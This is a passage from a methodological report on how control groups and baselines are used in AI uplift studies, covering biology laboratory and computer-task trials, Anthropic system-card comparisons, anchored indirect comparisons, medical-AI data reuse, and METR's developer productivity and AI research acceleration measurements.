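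Even control participants who follow the rules may see AI-written search answers and AI-written text on ordinary web pages. Researchers can block the search answers, but they can't reliably remove the pages. Blocking the answers makes sense if the control group is meant to represent life without chatbots, but not if it is meant to represent the internet as an attacker would find it today.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 scored criteria cover benchmarks, not uplift studies, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on control groups. It suggests that researchers may need to keep the control group off certain search engines and websites. It also recommends monitoring participants' devices and reporting the precautions and any notable violations.

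The appendix warns that participants may use AI after hours or share information with each other. Bonuses for success can make participants as determined as a real attacker, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues report several remedies, such as keeping the groups apart, lending participants restricted laptops, and offering an "amnesty" at the end so that people can admit to using AI without penalty.

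### An eight-week laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks chosen to model steps in producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance.

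The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Before assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course in using AI, so the course couldn't give either group an advantage in knowledge.

The study took unusually strict precautions with the control group. It supplied participants' laptops and blocked AI tools and AI search summaries on both the laptops and the network. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and they couldn't use email or messaging apps. In an exit survey, four of the 76 admitted to occasional AI use, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them didn't change any conclusion. AI use on that scale could have lowered the measured uplift only slightly, unless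 many others also used AI and didn't admit it.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the difference is about −10 to 7 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether AI helped or hindered.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of its members reached the step. In the basic cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, but this analysis is weaker because attendance came after random assignment and may have depended on how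 well people were doing.

Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

The trial also shows how wrong a predicted baseline can be. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. If the researchers had used the predicted 12% instead of a real control group, AI would have appeared to reduce success by about 7 percentage points. But in the cell-growing task, the control group did much better than the researchers had expected.

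### Can computer tasks replace laboratory work?

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so researchers often test people on problems they can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

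The study used two designs. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI over two months. This controls for differences in ability, but anything they learned from AI in one task could help them in a later task done without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, each worked in only one condition, usually on a single task.

Control participants had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. The researchers logged all AI use on the study's own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. Most people doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour without bonuses, so they had little reason to cheat. Any cheating would have made the fourfold difference look smaller.

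On three of the four task sets with expert results, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. That comparison is less reliable because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. This suggests that the gain was so large because the whole task was to find the right answer, so a novice could succeed by passing on what the model wrote. In a laboratory, a novice also has to carry out the instructions, notice when something looks wrong and work out why. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because seeing a technique is more useful than reading about it.

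Physical skill is only part of the explanation, however. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group first requested materials sooner than the control group but was about equally likely to request the right ones. People make that choice at a computer, without needing physical skill. The questions in a computer-based test may therefore be easier for AI than the planning that real laboratory work requires.

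The contrast between the two studies is a good reason not to use a fourfold gain on computer tasks as an estimate of the gain in a laboratory. It doesn't measure how much of the gain disappears in the laboratory, because the studies recruited different people, offered overlapping but different sets of models, and measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, while the main outcome in the laboratory study required success in three separate tasks. A direct test would randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then have each of them attempt the same task first at a computer and later in a laboratory.

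The only other physical trial here is too small to settle the question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, all new to this kind of laboratory work, to use the internet with or without ChatGPT. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had completed the task.

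Staff had helped anyone who got stuck, so the control group's baseline included some expert advice. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift and recommended tasks that few people can complete without AI. In the larger trial, by contrast, the core sequence was so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished it.

### Reassurance or a snapshot of 2025?

The case for reassurance is that the laboratory trial gave AI favourable conditions and still found no clear benefit in the main outcome. Participants had eight weeks to learn to use the best models of the time, which had fewer safeguards than the public versions. The researchers also provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. If mid-2025 chatbots had made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at such work, the pooled analysis would probably have shown it.

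But the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect that still matters. The researchers had planned for a success rate of 18.8% in the control group, and the actual rate of 6.6% gave them far less statistical power. They calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12% and nearly double the number of novices who could do the work.

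Small improvements in each task could produce an increase of this size. If people have a 40% chance of completing each of three independent steps, 6.4% will complete all three. If the chance rises to 50% per step, 12.5% will. Progress through the intermediate steps therefore deserves more attention than the main result alone would suggest.

The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. For example, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. But people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so simply using it more might not have helped.

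The study was also limited by time. Its sessions added up to 156 hours, while Anthropic's 2025 threshold assumed that an attacker might have a year. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that a complete novice at using AI would gain little at first but might do much better after six months of practice. Models have also improved considerably since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

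The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make novices several times more capable in the laboratory. It is weak evidence that they made no difference, and it can't show that a later model is safe. Repeating it for every new model would be expensive, so developers sometimes compare a new model with results from an earlier model's trial.

### Amazon's control groups

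A larger study from Amazon, also published in 2026, tested written plans instead of laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people with limited knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear science. Each planned an attack in one of these four domains, and experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the plans. Participants without the model had ordinary web search. The study divided them into three groups:

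| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan without the model | Revised it with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan without the model | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

To measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch, the researchers compared the treatment-only group with everyone who worked without the model on day 1. This made the control group about twice as large as the treatment group and the baseline more precise. The researchers tried to give the three groups similar levels of experience with AI, but the groups may still have differed in other ways. If the search engine showed AI answers, the control group also had some help from AI.

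To measure how much the model helped people improve an existing plan, the researchers compared the crossover group's plans on day 2 with the same people's plans on day 1. This comparison has no concurrent control. People often improve their work when they return to it the next day, and any such improvement would be counted as uplift from the model. With a fourth group that revised its plans using only web search, the researchers could have measured how much people improve without the model.

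Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the same rating improved in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests.

The control groups greatly affected the conclusion. The experts also rated the model's instructions without comparing them with anything, and judged 19% to 69% of them to be at expert level, depending on the domain, which was enough to exceed the study's threshold in all four. But expert-level instructions may add little if people can find equally good ones on the web.

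Requiring both comparisons to show a gain makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss. A model that greatly helped people write plans from scratch but did little to improve existing ones would pass. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of their plans, but the result didn't count as material uplift. A developer that wants to show a model is safe would need a stricter test, which the model fails if either comparison shows a large gain.

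## Can an earlier model's trial be reused to judge its successor?

AI models change faster than researchers can run trials with people. By the time the results of the eight-week laboratory trial appeared in 2026, developers had replaced the models it tested. Evaluators therefore often compare a new model's results with those of groups from earlier trials.

### Two trials on one chart

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a comparison of this kind. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol, with help from either a model or the internet alone. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

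| Group | People | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 | 3 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Earlier trial: internet only | 11 | 4 | – |
| Earlier trial: Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |

The 11.6 figure comes from *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the system card. It may be slightly off, because the summary gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 instead of 6.6. For the earlier control group, Anthropic's text gives only a relative score, which this report uses below.

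On these averages, Opus 4.6 looks worse than Opus 4.5, the model it replaced. But the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day, and the two trials may have recruited people of different ability. Anthropic warns that the trial conditions may explain some of the differences.

The newer trial also included an older result. Anthropic had published the 6.6 for Opus 4.6 in February, in that model's system card. The February trial had a control group too, and the April card doesn't specify whether the six control participants it reports were the same people. If they were, Mythos Preview's control group was historical, though only about two months old and with the same time limit.

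### What can groups of 6 to 12 people show?

The margins of error depend on how much individuals varied within each group. Anthropic's text doesn't give this, so the table assumes a standard deviation of 3 failures:

| Comparison | Difference in failures | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview against internet only | 7.3 fewer | ±3.2 |
| Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 | 2.3 fewer | ±2.7 |
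| Opus 4.6 against Opus 4.5 | 1.0 more | ±2.8 |

Mythos Preview's advantage over the internet is much too large to be due to chance, and Anthropic reports that it was statistically significant. Its advantage over Opus 4.6 is less certain, but with a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error would shrink to ±1.8 and Mythos Preview would be clearly ahead. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 would still be within the margin of error, even before accounting for the extra day.

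In a group of six, one person can change the result considerably. Replacing someone who had 12 failures with someone who had 3 would have lowered the control group's average by 1.5.

None of the 12 participants produced a complete protocol, but in a group this small, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%.

Anthropic also reported in February that a separate trial, using a different task, found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That trial was small too, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally helpful, but it provides no evidence that Opus 4.6 is less helpful.

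### Comparing each model with its own control group

Medical researchers often need to compare two drugs that nobody has tested against each other. If separate trials compared each drug with a placebo, they can use an anchored indirect comparison, also called Bucher's method after a 1997 paper by Heiner Bucher and colleagues. They first calculate each drug's effect relative to its own control group, then subtract one effect from the other. For two AI models, the calculation is

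d = (M₂ − K₂) − (M₁ − K₁),

where M₁ and M₂ are the average results with the old and new models, and K₁ and K₂ are the averages of their control groups. If the second trial's participants were more able, or had more time, and this improved both of its groups equally, the improvement cancels out. Comparing M₂ with M₁ directly would credit it to the new model.

Anthropic followed the first step of this method in its November 2025 system card for Opus 4.5. Participants in that trial had four days, compared with two in the trial of an older model, Opus 4, and the control group did better as well. Anthropic therefore calculated each model's uplift from its own control group. People with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as their control group, and people with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as theirs. Dividing the models' scores by these ratios gives the approximate control scores:

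| | Opus 4 trial (2 days) | Opus 4.5 trial (4 days) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the model | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Score with internet only | 0.27 | 0.34 | +0.07 |
| Difference | 0.22 | 0.33 | +0.10 |

More than a third of the apparent improvement also occurred in people who had no model. Measured as a ratio, the improvement falls from 34% in the raw scores to 8% after anchoring. Evaluators should choose between differences and ratios before they see the results, since one may show a much larger improvement than the other.

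The same calculation removes much of Opus 4.6's apparent decline. People using Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, which is 0.09 below the 0.61 scored by people using Opus 4.5. But the newer control group scored only 0.27, according to *Section 2*, another online summary of the Mythos Preview card. If the older control group scored 0.34, Opus 4.6 raised scores by 0.25 and Opus 4.5 by 0.27, a difference of 0.02.

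This estimate is rough, partly because the old results changed. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures for Opus 4.5. In February, it reported 0.61 and 5.6 for the same model without explaining the revision. Stricter grading alone wouldn't explain it, since the score fell but so did the number of critical failures. Anthropic may also have revised the old control group's score. With the original 0.668, the anchored gap would be 0.08 instead of 0.02. Regrading both trials' protocols together would remove this doubt.

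### The cost of anchoring

Anchoring makes the result less precise because the chance errors of all four groups add up:

Var(d) = Var(M₁) + Var(K₁) + Var(M₂) + Var(K₂).

With a standard deviation of 3 failures, anchoring widens the margin of error for Opus 4.6 against Opus 4.5 from ±2.8 to ±4.1. For groups of this size, anchoring reduces the typical error only if the difference in trial conditions shifted the results by more than about 1.5 failures. But the raw comparison's smaller margin is misleading because it excludes any such shift.

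Larger groups would help, but an anchored comparison needs a lot of people. A trial that randomly assigned people to either model would need about 280 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one failure. An anchored comparison of two separate trials with equal groups would need about 1,130 in total. Reusing an old trial therefore saves less than it seems to, unless that trial was large.

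Anchoring also works only if the model's effect would have been the same under the other trial's conditions. Suppose an extra day lets people with a model fix two more failures, but lets people with only the internet fix one more. The model from the longer trial then looks better by one fix only because of the extra day. The control groups must also have equivalent tools. If AI-written search answers became available between the trials, the newer model could seem less useful. These control groups use today's internet, although Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools of 2023.

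An evaluator who still has the old model can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning some of the new participants to it. The evaluator can then combine those participants' results with the old trial's, giving the old trial's less weight, for example with a power prior.

Developers can compare old and new models more cheaply by running both as agents on the same task, without recruiting anyone. In five runs without a human participant, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures, about as many as people using it did. But such runs measure what a model can do by itself, and people using it may do much worse, as happened in the medical-advice study.

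### Reusing outcomes where two models agree

Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a more selective kind of reuse. Their design, BRIDGE, is for AI models that identify patients at high risk of a disease. For example, a model might read mammograms and flag women at high risk of breast cancer. A trial would then randomly assign the flagged women to an extra MRI scan or usual care.

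When a new version of the model is ready, researchers run it on the mammograms from the old trial. If both versions flag a woman, they can reuse her outcome, because the new version would have led to the same choice of care. They need to recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new version flags. Women flagged only by the old version drop out of the analysis. If c is the share of the new version's high-risk patients whom the old version also flags, then

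effect of the scan = c × (effect among patients both flag) + (1 − c) × (effect among patients only the new version flags).

Suppose c is 47%, and the extra scan prevents 6 advanced cancers per 1,000 women among those both versions flag and 4 per 1,000 among the rest. The overall effect is 0.47 × 6 + 0.53 × 4, or about 4.9 per 1,000. The reused patients were randomly assigned in the same trial to have the scan or not, so this design is less vulnerable to drift than a trial that borrows only a control group.

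Nercessian and colleagues calculated how much reusing old records would save in a simulated trial of Mirai, a breast cancer model. An entirely new trial would need 20,392 women. Of the women in Mirai's top 5% for risk, 46.6% were also in an earlier model's top 5%, so 9,503 old records could be reused. At $1,500 per research MRI, that would save about $2.85 million.

The 46.6% reduction in recruitment follows from the overlap and assumes that the old trial is complete and as large as the new one. Halfway through the old trial, only half as many records would be available. In other pairs of models for breast cancer, heart disease and sepsis, the overlap ranged from 2.5% to 64.8%. The lowest figure came from comparing Mirai with a model trained to judge breast density instead of cancer risk.

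### What has to stay the same

The central assumption is exchangeability. Patients with the same recorded characteristics and the same recommendation must have the same average outcome in either trial, whichever version of the model made the recommendation. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for judging whether this is plausible:

| Area | What must match between the trials |
|---|---|
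| Population | Entry rules, recruitment, patients' characteristics, rates of disease and responses to treatment |
| Outcome | Definitions and methods of measurement |
| Intervention | The care that follows a recommendation |
| Implementation | How closely clinicians follow the model, and how staff measure the data it uses |

The first three areas resemble Pocock's criteria. The fourth is specific to AI, because a recommendation can affect a patient only if someone acts on it. Researchers can use trial records to check much of the list, including how often clinicians overrode the model.

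Even a sound trial with a random control group doesn't protect against every kind of drift. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of more high-risk women starting to take tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer. If this cut the rate of advanced cancer among flagged women from 2% to 1%, a scan that prevents 30% of these cancers would prevent 3 per 1,000 flagged women instead of 6. The old trial's outcomes would then overstate the scan's benefit.

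### Why conversations are harder to reuse

The medical design works because the model gives a yes-or-no answer and the patient's outcome depends on the care that follows, so two models that both flag a patient are interchangeable for that patient. Chatbots rarely give identical answers, so evaluators would have to decide when two answers are similar enough. Even the same advice in different words may have a different effect.

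Small differences also add up over a conversation, because a user's next message depends on the model's previous answer. A mammogram, by contrast, is the same whichever model reads it. If a new model's reply is equivalent to the old one's 90% of the time, independently for each reply, only about 12% of 20-reply conversations will match all the way through.

Reuse is more realistic for a safeguard that makes simple decisions, such as a filter that allows or blocks each request to an otherwise unchanged chatbot. If the old and new filters would have made the same decisions throughout a recorded session, the evaluator can reuse its outcome. New participants are needed only for sessions in which the filters disagree. Finding those participants is harder than in medicine, because a hospital can run both models on a patient's scan before enrolling her, whereas an evaluator doesn't know what someone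 will ask until the session is under way.

### Controls in later system cards

Developers can avoid control groups by setting an absolute threshold, but results may then depend on the conditions of the trial. In November 2025, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 critical failures, or a score more than twice the control group's, as an important sign of growing capability. In February 2026, it lowered the failure threshold to 1.8, arguing that this better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a protocol in practice. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old threshold but was far from meeting the new one. Anthropic made the change before it published that result, and it had warned that the original threshold was very conservative. Still, anyone comparing the verdicts in successive cards needs to know that the standard changed.

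The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 used several kinds of baseline. In one trial, Anthropic compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet. A trial this small can reveal a very large effect, since all seven would outscore all three by chance only once in 120 times. However, it can't measure the effect's size precisely.

In another exercise, teams had 16 hours to work with the model. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Nobody did the work without AI, so the size of the speed-up depends on that estimate. Experts predicted nearly twice the actual success rate for the laboratory trial's control group, which is a reason to treat the graders' estimate with caution.

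For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic ran no trials with people because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5 in this area. One automated task did have a human baseline, taken from 57 people tested since 2018. That baseline is a historical control, and software and AI tools have changed over those years.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, a commentary on a later release, argues that assessments of the most serious biological and chemical risks have drifted from formal tests towards "vibe checks" because models repeatedly passed the formal tests.

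An evaluator can reasonably rely on an earlier model's assessment after establishing that the new model is weaker in every relevant way, since such a model shouldn't add risk. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on several of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied partly on a 24-hour protein-design project to compare them. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 designs in one run and none in the other. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated these experiments at scale, and three runs are too few to show how often the ranking would be reversed.

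## What if people will no longer work without AI?

An uplift study normally needs some participants to work without AI. Software developers are increasingly unwilling to do this, which makes it hard to measure how much AI speeds up their work. The best-documented example comes from two studies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The first, in early 2025, had a real control group. In the second, which began that August, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR called the results unreliable.

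### Why the speed of research matters for safety

AI research involves a lot of programming, so if AI makes programmers much faster, companies may reach dangerous capabilities sooner and have less time to develop safeguards. Anthropic therefore has a safety threshold based on the pace of its own research. According to METR researcher Kwa (2026), the company said in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling its overall rate of progress. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, a main question was whether AI was already "dramatically" accelerating research at Anthropic.

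To answer that question, evaluators need to know how fast the research would have gone without AI. But few programmers at such companies still write much code by hand.

### A trial with a real control group

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours each.

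Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still thought AI had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

The result may not apply to other programmers, since people who know their code so well probably have less to gain from AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if effects varied between studies as much as they do in medicine and economics, a repeat of the trial could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The trial is stronger evidence that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

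### The imagined baseline

A developer who reports that AI saved 20% of the time has seen how long the work took with AI, but has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. If the developer believes AI saved 20%, they are imagining that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, because 119 is 80% of 149. That baseline is almost 50% too high, so a 19% increase in time looks like a 20% saving.

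The trial also relied on developers to report how long each task took, but they reported times for work they had actually done, both with and without AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may have had unusual views about AI.

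Anthropic has used a staff survey as evidence about the risk from automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

### When developers avoid the control condition

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second study. It used the same basic design with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but paid only $50 an hour.

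| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second study, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second study, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much. Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The lower pay probably made developers more reluctant too.

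A simple example shows how withholding tasks lowers the estimate. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 10 hours without AI. AI reduces six of them to 9 hours and the other four to 2 hours:

| Tasks submitted | Average without AI | Average with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 hours | 6.2 hours | 38% |
| Six ordinary tasks and two that gain most | 10 hours | 7.25 hours | 27.5% |
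| Six ordinary tasks only | 10 hours | 9 hours | 10% |

Random assignment gives a fair comparison for the tasks developers submit, but no information about the tasks they leave out. The estimate is also too low if developers who refuse to take part would have gained more from AI than those who join. METR therefore regards its estimates as a probable lower bound.

A separate problem arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If half of the submitted tasks take 5 hours without AI and half take 15, and AI saves 20% on all of them, the true averages are 10 hours without AI and 8 with it. But if developers abandon half of the long tasks they have to do without AI, the ones they finish without AI average 8.3 hours, and AI appears to save only 4%. Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take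 can correct for this only as far as their predictions were accurate.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated from METR's data that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to 20% under the assumption that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the cases with the largest observed gains.

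However, the missing tasks may have been quite different. If they made up half of all work and AI shortened them as much as one developer described, from 20 hours to 2, the overall saving would be about 48%, making developers almost twice as fast. METR knows roughly how many developers withheld tasks, but not what share of their work those tasks made up, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether the gain was modest or very large.

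### Alternatives to a group without AI

METR has suggested several other designs, each with its own weaknesses:

| Design | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or withhold tasks | A few unusual days may not represent normal work |
| Fixed tasks for everyone | Developers can't choose which tasks to submit | The tasks may not resemble real work, and people can still refuse to join |
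| Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing | Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks | More may refuse or drop out, and the estimate is less precise |
| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | People choose when to use AI, so tasks with and without it may differ |
| Surveys | Nobody has to give up AI, and questions can cover all kinds of work | Respondents have to imagine the baseline |

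Assigning each developer to work with or without AI is less precise than assigning each task, because developers differ in speed. With 57 developers, researchers would compare about 28 people with 29 others, however many tasks each person did. METR also tests AI agents working alone, which requires no control group but doesn't measure how much an agent helps a person.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave every participant AI, which avoids most of the reasons for refusing. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

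This comparison measures how much the newer model adds to the older one, not how much AI helps in total. Researchers could compare each new model with the last and multiply the results, but errors would accumulate. The first model in the chain would also still need a comparison with people working without AI. The pilot used only one task, with an easily measured result, so the gain could be quite different in research that requires more judgment.

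Researchers can use records of ordinary work instead of setting artificial tasks. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff had spent gave speed-ups between about 1.5-fold and 13-fold.

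METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit because people use the tool where they expect it to help, and some of the work would never have been worth doing by hand. METR checked the language model's estimates against 34 from staff, but the staff were also imagining how long the work would have taken, so agreement between the two can't show that either was right.

Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method on work by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool. Three language models estimated how long the contributors' code would have taken to write without AI. By their estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced code that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. For the median code change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the implied time savings as an upper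 limit.

Researchers can compare real work at companies with and without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 718 firms that adopted AI programming tools at different times. Comparing changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that hadn't yet removes the effect of stable differences between them. But this method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, and it becomes harder to use as fewer firms remain without AI. AI increased coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry over to how much software firms produced. With AI agents, reviewing code took longer and more changes needed revision. Measuring only how fast people write code would therefore overstate how much faster the whole firm works.

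### Could old data replace the missing group?

Researchers could also compare people using today's AI with times recorded before AI was common. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would have taken a person without AI in 2022. Engineers would repeat the tasks with each new model, for about $10,000 per model. This would avoid recruiting a new control group, but the baseline would still be imagined because the times are estimates, such as 80 hours to write a simple program interpreter.

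Recorded times would be better, and METR has published the data from its first trial. But those developers worked on public projects, so a newer model may have seen their solutions during training. Programming tools have also changed, and developers who rarely write code by hand may be slower at it than they were in 2022. If so, a new control group would show what would happen if people lost access to AI tomorrow, while the old data would better show how much faster they have become since 2022.

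The mix of tasks matters as well, because people do more of what AI makes cheap. METR (2026) illustrates this with a developer who works eight hours a day. Writing a document always takes one hour, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Before AI, the developer spends half the day on each, producing 4 documents and 0.8 code changes. With AI, the same division of time produces 4 of each:

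| Comparison | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old mix of tasks | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 67% |
| Value of a day's work | 1.79 | 4 | 124% |
| Time for the new mix of tasks | 24 hours | 8 hours | 200% |

Here value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. If developers divide their time sensibly, the gain in value normally lies between the other two figures, so old tasks tend to understate the benefit of AI and new tasks tend to overstate it. For a safety threshold, understating the benefit is the more dangerous mistake. In this example, someone who tested only the old tasks would conclude that AI had not doubled the developer's output, although it had more than doubled its value.

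Kwa used old data to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time researchers used to spend coding, a standard economic model gives

gain in researcher output = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers produce about 2.8 times as much. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the amount of useful code has grown about 4.4-fold, and researchers produce only 2.1 times as much.

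Research also depends on computing power, so faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same amount. Kwa cites a rough estimate in which the pace of progress is proportional to researcher output raised to the power 0.55. A 2.8-fold gain in output would then make progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain. Kwa's own central estimate of the gain in researcher output is about 2.5-fold, though some of his colleagues disagree.

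### Measuring progress at Anthropic

METR later estimated the pace of progress directly, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. The team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

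The baseline was Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is a historical control, so other changes at the company could explain part of the difference. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

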